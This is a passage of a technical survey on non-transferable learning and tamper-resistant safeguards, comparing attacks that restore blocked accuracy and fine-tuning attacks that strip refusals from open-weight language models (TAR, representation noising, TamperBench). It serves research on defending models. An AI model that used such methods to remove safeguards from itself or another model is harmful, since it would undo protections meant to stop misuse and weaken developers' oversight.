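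| Method | Before attack | Source fine-tuning | TransNTL (source data) | Unlabelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9 | 10.0 | 44.3 | 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.6 | 10.9 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 16.2 | 63.7 | 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 38.1 | 60.1 | 56.7 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 11.4 | 60.6 | 43.6 |

Except in SOPHON, ordinary fine-tuning on source data restores almost no accuracy on unauthorized data, which agrees with the watermark-removal tests in the original paper. A restricted model already classifies source pictures correctly, so further training on them should change it little.

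TransNTL, the attack that Hong and colleagues introduced in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, does much better with the same data. It began with an observation about models trained to fail on a single target, with MNIST as the source and MNIST-M as the target. When Hong and colleagues added moderate random noise to MNIST images, an ordinary model still classified 95.6% of them correctly. The NTL model classified 66.1% correctly and the CUTI-domain model 9.1%, which is no better than guessing. Both also failed on house numbers, which they had not been trained to fail on. The training had taught them to succeed only on a narrow range of images and to fail well beyond the target, which would also affect an honest customer with a noisy camera.

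The restricted models put slightly altered source pictures into the same class as target pictures, with the same excessive confidence. An attacker who has no target pictures can therefore use altered source pictures instead. TransNTL retrains the model until it treats altered and unaltered source pictures alike, which also restores its ability to classify target pictures. An unrestricted model scores 65.7% on this pair, and after the attack, four of the five methods score within six points of that. The original NTL resists the attack best, at 44.3%.

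CUTI-domain was easier to break than NTL on every pair of domains in the paper that introduced the attack. This may be because CUTI-domain trains the model to fail on images that look like the source, so the restricted images include some similar to those the attacker already has.

The TransNTL attack also weakens the owner's signature, which is the model's low accuracy on pictures carrying the ownership patch. After the attack, an NTL model trained on VisDA scored 85.3% on patched pictures, up from 16.3%, and 91.3% on unpatched ones. A gap that small would be hard to use as proof of ownership in court. On CIFAR10 the signature partly survived. The NTL model scored 38.3% on patched pictures and 77.3% on the rest, a wider gap than an ordinary model showed.

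Hong and colleagues propose a defence that follows from their diagnosis. Before releasing the restricted model, the owner trains it with an added term that makes it give the same answers on altered source pictures as on the originals. They tested this with CUTI-domain. The defence worked completely on CIFAR10 to STL10, where target accuracy after the attack stayed at 10.0%, compared with 62.3% without the defence. It helped only partly on VisDA, where the attack still raised target accuracy to 23.6%, compared with 31.2% without the defence and 34.0% for an unrestricted model. The defence trains on the same collection of alterations that the attack uses, so the perfect score on CIFAR10 is a best case. An attacker who knew of the defence could look for other alterations, and the paper's main results do not cover that.

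Some attackers have target pictures but no labels for them. This is realistic, since photographing house numbers is easier than labelling the photographs. NTLBench tests six methods that engineers use legitimately to adapt a model to a new domain when they have neither labels for it nor the source data. The best of them brings NTL to 52.8%, more than TransNTL did. The most similar test in the 2022 paper, which tried to remove the restriction using unlabelled pictures from similar domains, recovered nothing. Because the six methods in NTLBench use no outside labels, nearly all the knowledge of which pictures are cats and which are trucks must have come from the restricted model. This is good evidence that NTL hides this knowledge more than it destroys it.

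But 52.8% is the best result from six methods. The other five left NTL with between 9.2% and 29.6% on the target, and two of them also ruined its performance on the source. An attacker without labels can't measure which method worked, but could find out by labelling a hundred pictures by hand. The ranking of the defences also changes with the attack. H-NTL is the most resistant to unlabelled adaptation and the least resistant to TransNTL, so an owner can't choose a defence without guessing what the attacker will have.

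Keeping the weights private is not enough either. In *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who cannot alter a model can still recover much of the blocked accuracy.

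## Can a model be made to resist fine-tuning on forbidden data?

An attacker who has labelled target pictures can fine-tune the restricted model on them. Most papers that introduced NTL methods never tested this attack. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method designed to resist it. The aim, which the paper calls *non-fine-tunable learning*, is a model that keeps working on the source and still does badly on the target after an attacker fine-tunes it on target data. NTL is the special case in which the attacker does no fine-tuning.

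Deng and colleagues were more worried about misuse than theft. Their examples include adapting a public image classifier to guess people's sexual orientation, or an image generator to make explicit pictures. The defender must know the forbidden use in advance and have data for it, as in target-specified NTL.

### Rehearsing the attack

SOPHON looks for parameters that minimize

−(average target loss after fine-tuning) + μ · (source loss)

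where μ sets the balance between the two aims. No formula gives the loss after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is itself a long optimization. SOPHON therefore simulates it during training, which alternates between two loops.

The first loop copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on target data for up to 50 steps, as an attacker would. It tests the copy on other target pictures after each step, adds up the results, and changes the original model so that its copies would learn less. Deng and colleagues compute the gradient at the copies and apply it directly to the original, which avoids the exact calculation's need to trace how each copy depends on the original through all the steps. This shortcut comes from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which finds parameters from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but SOPHON uses it to find parameters from which the model learns one task slowly.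 The simulated attacks vary in learning rate and batch size, and some start with a random last layer, so that the model learns to resist more than one fine-tuning setup.

The second loop is ordinary training on source data, which repairs the damage from the first. The default setting alternates them 800 times.

Ordinary cross-entropy makes the first loop unstable because its gradient grows as the model gets worse, as in the original NTL. SOPHON offers two replacements. The first loss is −log(1 − p), where p is again the probability of the true class. Its gradient on that class's score is p, which is 0.95 when the model is confidently right and 0.0025 when it is badly wrong. This loss blocks only the labelled task, so a model could lose the ability to classify faces by race and keep other abilities on the same faces. The second loss pushes the model toward giving every class the same probability,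 and its gradient vanishes when the probabilities are equal. It needs no labels, but it blocks every classification task on those pictures.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues trained an image network called CAFormer on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, and tried to stop anyone from adapting it to CIFAR-10. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs of fine-tuning and, for comparison, accuracy on ImageNette before fine-tuning.

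| Starting point | Source, before | All weights | New last layer, all weights | New last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.6 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 44.5 |
| NTL | 90.2 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 56.2 |
| SOPHON | 96.2 | 15.2 | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| Random weights | – | 62.7 | – | – |

When an attacker updated all the weights, NTL's resistance lasted only a few epochs. After one epoch, the NTL model scored 11.7% and the original model 42.8%, but after five epochs they scored 72.5% and 78.5%. SOPHON still scored near chance after 5,000 fine-tuning steps, 100 times as many as were simulated during its training.

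The NTL theory left open whether the features still separate the target classes. The last column shows that they do in this experiment. A new last layer trained on the NTL model's features reached 56.2%, more than one trained on the original model's features. This may be because NTL trains on labelled target pictures, which the original model never saw.

### Training from scratch is always possible

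Someone with enough labelled data to fine-tune a model can also reset its weights to random values and train from scratch. No defence can prevent this, so a defence can at most remove the advantage of starting from the released model. In the CIFAR-10 test, fine-tuning the undefended model reached 84.8% accuracy, 22.1 points above the 62.7% reached by training from scratch. SOPHON removed all of that advantage, reducing accuracy after fine-tuning to 15.2%. The drop below 62.7% gives the owner little extra protection, because a sensible attacker would train a new model instead.

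An attacker could also exceed 62.7%, since well-chosen networks trained for longer from scratch pass 90% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy an attacker can reach depends on their data, time and computers, so removing the head start matters most when training from scratch is expensive. It can cost many millions of dollars for a large language model, but is often inexpensive for a small image classifier.

SOPHON's result for image generation looks more like a delay. Deng and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-100 and tried to stop it from learning faces. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for training from scratch. But the error had fallen from 0.913 after one epoch to 0.750 after fifteen, and was still falling when the test ended.

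### A second test with the opposite result

NTLBench, the benchmark by Hong and colleagues, ranks the methods very differently. Its attackers fine-tuned the models on labelled target data in four ways, for up to 50 epochs. For each method, the table shows the attack that reached the highest target accuracy on the CIFAR and STL pair.

| Method | Source accuracy, before → after | Target accuracy, before → after |
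|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9 → 23.9 | 9.9 → 37.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 → 13.3 | 10.7 → 15.9 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 → 84.7 | 9.9 → 53.3 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 → 51.9 | 11.3 → 58.4 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 → 68.0 | 24.8 → 72.9 |

SOPHON, the only one of the five designed to resist this attack, did worst. It scored 72.9% on the target after fine-tuning, higher than the 65.7% an unrestricted model scores without fine-tuning.

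NTL's 37.8% is weak evidence that NTL resists fine-tuning, because the attack also ruined the model on the source. Another version of the attack left the model at 13.9% on the source and 17.6% on the target. The fine-tuning seems to have broken the network, which an attacker would notice and try again with a lower learning rate. The same thing could have happened to CUTI-domain, which ended near chance on both domains.

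SOPHON's failure is harder to explain. The benchmark used VGG-13, an older and simpler network than CAFormer. VGG was the weakest of the architectures that Deng and colleagues tested, but their fine-tuned VGG model reached only 18.0%. The difference in architecture is therefore unlikely to explain the benchmark's 72.9%, unless details of the two VGG networks matter a great deal. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, since the benchmark's attackers had only a tenth as much as the owner, while Deng and colleagues gave attacker and defender equal shares of the target training data.

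The choice of domains may matter more. ImageNette contains classes such as churches and petrol pumps, while CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles. Even the unprotected model scored only 9.3% on CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning, because its outputs stood for ImageNette's classes. CIFAR and STL, by contrast, share their labels. A model protected on that pair has to recognize trucks in one dataset but be unable to learn to recognize them in the other. Training that preserves its ability to recognize trucks in one dataset probably also preserves much of what an attacker needs to teach it to recognize them in the other.

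The benchmark's SOPHON model also performed poorly before any attack. Its source accuracy was almost 19 points below that of ordinary training, and its target accuracy was well above chance. Hong and colleagues trained every method for at most 50 epochs, although they note that SOPHON needs an extremely high number. They also chose each method's settings by its accuracy before any attack, which does not measure resistance to fine-tuning.

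It remains unclear whether SOPHON fails when the domains share classes or whether the benchmark tested a badly trained SOPHON model. Running the benchmark's attacks on the model from the SOPHON paper would help. The benchmark also needs two controls that are missing from its main tables: an unprotected VGG-13 fine-tuned on the same data, and one trained on that data from scratch. If training from scratch also reached 72.9%, which seems unlikely with so little data, SOPHON would have met its own standard.

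The survey by Hong and colleagues lists two other methods that their inventors tested against fine-tuning on the target. ArchLock searches for network designs that perform badly on the target even with the best weights it can find. NTP makes the target classes overlap in feature space, which directly addresses the weakness that a new last layer exploits.

### Separate routes to the same idea

Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an *open-weight model*. Developers of open-weight language models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, but a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. *Tamper resistance* is the degree to which such safeguards survive deliberate changes to the parameters. Hong and colleagues describe defences against harmful fine-tuning as variants of NTL's objectives, with harmless requests as the source and harmful ones as the target. The defences do resemble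 NTL, but only some of them were developed from it.

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed rehearsing the attacker's fine-tuning two years before SOPHON. The goal was to make harmful adaptation so hard that "an adversary would rather start from scratch". In a small experiment, the method largely prevented a BERT-style language model from learning to identify people's gender while keeping its ability to classify their professions. A simpler loss that opposed the harmful task without rehearsing the attack had little effect. The paper's introduction and review of existing safeguards start from the misuse of public models and never mention NTL, which suggests but doesn't prove that the idea arose independently of NTL.

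*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) draws explicitly on NTL. It cites the original NTL paper for the claim that raising a model's loss on harmful text removes information about that text from its features. It attributes this claim to Theorem 2, but the claim is actually Theorem 1, which fails for a model that always answers "true label plus one". The paper's own experiments also count against the claim. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at the highest learning rate tested, a Llama 2 chat model scored 0.73 on a scale of harmfulness, while one that had first been trained to have a high loss on harmful text scored 0.77.

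Representation noising therefore adds another term, which makes the features of harmful text resemble random noise. Rosati and colleagues measure the resemblance with MMD, the distance that NTL increases, and train the model to reduce it. The resulting model scored 0.12 after the same attack, and its scores on seven general tests changed by at most 0.02. The protection disappeared when they kept the first ten or so layers fixed during the defence, which suggests that changing only the later layers leaves enough in the earlier ones for an attacker to restore the harmful behaviour. The defence could also fail against higher learning rates, more data, or, more seriously, harmful questions from a different collection, since an attacker chooses the questions.

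A third method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), belongs mainly to the line from self-destructing models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) does not cite NTL, and it cites SOPHON only as concurrent work that extends the approach of Henderson and colleagues to image models. The SOPHON paper, however, describes NTL as its predecessor. So does *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with SOPHON and applies non-fine-tunable learning to text-to-image models. PATRONUS trains the part that draws the final image to produce blanks for unsafe content, then simulates attacks on that part and on the image generator behind it. Li and colleagues report that the protection lasted through 500 steps of malicious fine-tuning, while two earlier defences failed after about two and ten steps.

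### How TAR works and how it fared

TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as training to refuse or to give scrambled answers on a dangerous subject. It then repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copies for 64 steps as an attacker might, and measures how harmful they are. As in SOPHON, it uses the gradient from the copies to update the original. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions good on harmless text and its internal activations close to what they were before this training.

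Tamirisa and colleagues found that, for dangerous knowledge, whether this worked depended on the choice of loss. When they trained the model to raise the attacker's cross-entropy, that loss became very large for the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They had more success training the model to make the copies' predictions as uncertain as possible, which eventually held the attacker back at every rehearsed step.

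They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security, where guessing gives 25%. After up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks per subject, most of 500 steps, average accuracy lay between 27% and 35%. The unprotected model scored between 46% and 71%. The price was 10.6 points of accuracy on other subjects. Protection of refusals was much weaker: after attacks the TAR model still complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker won't spend a large fraction of what pretraining cost, because someone with that budget could train a model without safeguards. (An attacker could also download a comparable model that has no such protection.)

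Independent tests have produced less favourable results. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, reflects how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

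TAR lowered the worst result for its Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any tampering, the protected model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected one. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. Careful tuning helped some of them against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Booster, for example, reduced one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore reduce accidental damage from a customer's fine-tuning even if they don't stop a determined attacker.

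The results don't contradict everything in the TAR paper, because TamperBench measured whether models still refuse, while TAR's best results were on questions that test knowledge. But TamperBench's searches over settings expose a common weakness in the original papers. A defender who rehearses a limited range of attacks and then tests a similar range will overestimate the protection. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found TAR less reliable against learning rates and kinds of fine-tuning unlike those rehearsed in training.

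### Making all fine-tuning harder

SOPHON and TAR require the defender to know what to forbid. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Private Mask Pre-Training, which is meant to make a model hard to fine-tune on any data. The paper cites SOPHON but not NTL. After a short warm-up, the developer selects the 70% of weights with the largest gradients, freezes the rest at their random starting values, and trains only the selected ones. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps the list of selected ones, the *mask*, secret. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the frozen weights, which should disrupt what training stored in the selected ones. Authorized users get the mask, so they can fine-tune only the selected weights.

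The effect is modest. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, full fine-tuning brought a model with TinyLlama's design to 83.1% with ordinary pretraining and 76.0% with the mask. Both versions started at about 51%, so the protected model still gained more than three quarters as much as the ordinary one. Across the nine tasks, the mask lowered the score by at most about 16 points.

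Those starting scores also weaken the claim that the method preserves a model's ability. Chance on SST-2 is about 50%, and most of the other scores before fine-tuning were also near chance, with or without the mask. The developers had trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model on only about 164 million tokens (pieces of text), which is very little for its size. Two models that can barely do the tasks will get similar scores even if the mask has damaged one of them, so it remains untested whether the method would preserve a useful model's abilities. A random mask of the same size hindered fine-tuning less, which suggests that the choice of weights matters.

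The paper's theoretical result doesn't fill this gap. Its proposition is that one step of fine-tuning without the mask raises the expected loss on the *pretraining* data. A model can get worse at predicting its old text while getting better at judging film reviews, so this would not show that fine-tuning fails. The proof is also incomplete, because it relies on a term proportional to the square of the step size without determining the sign of another term proportional to the step size itself. For the small steps that the proposition assumes, the second term is larger whenever it isn't zero, and it could make the loss fall.

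### Leaving the material out

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that protecting a model's refusals does not remove the harmful knowledge it acquired in pretraining. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by omitting dangerous material from the training data. Hossain and colleagues name "ignorance-based" safeguards as an alternative to refusals, but tested only refusals.

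Leaving material out of pretraining has one advantage over blocking access to knowledge the model already has, because an attacker can't recover specific facts that the model never learned and must find them elsewhere. But omission doesn't make the model harder to teach. An attacker who collects the missing material can fine-tune on it and still get the full benefit of the rest of pretraining, which SOPHON was designed to remove.
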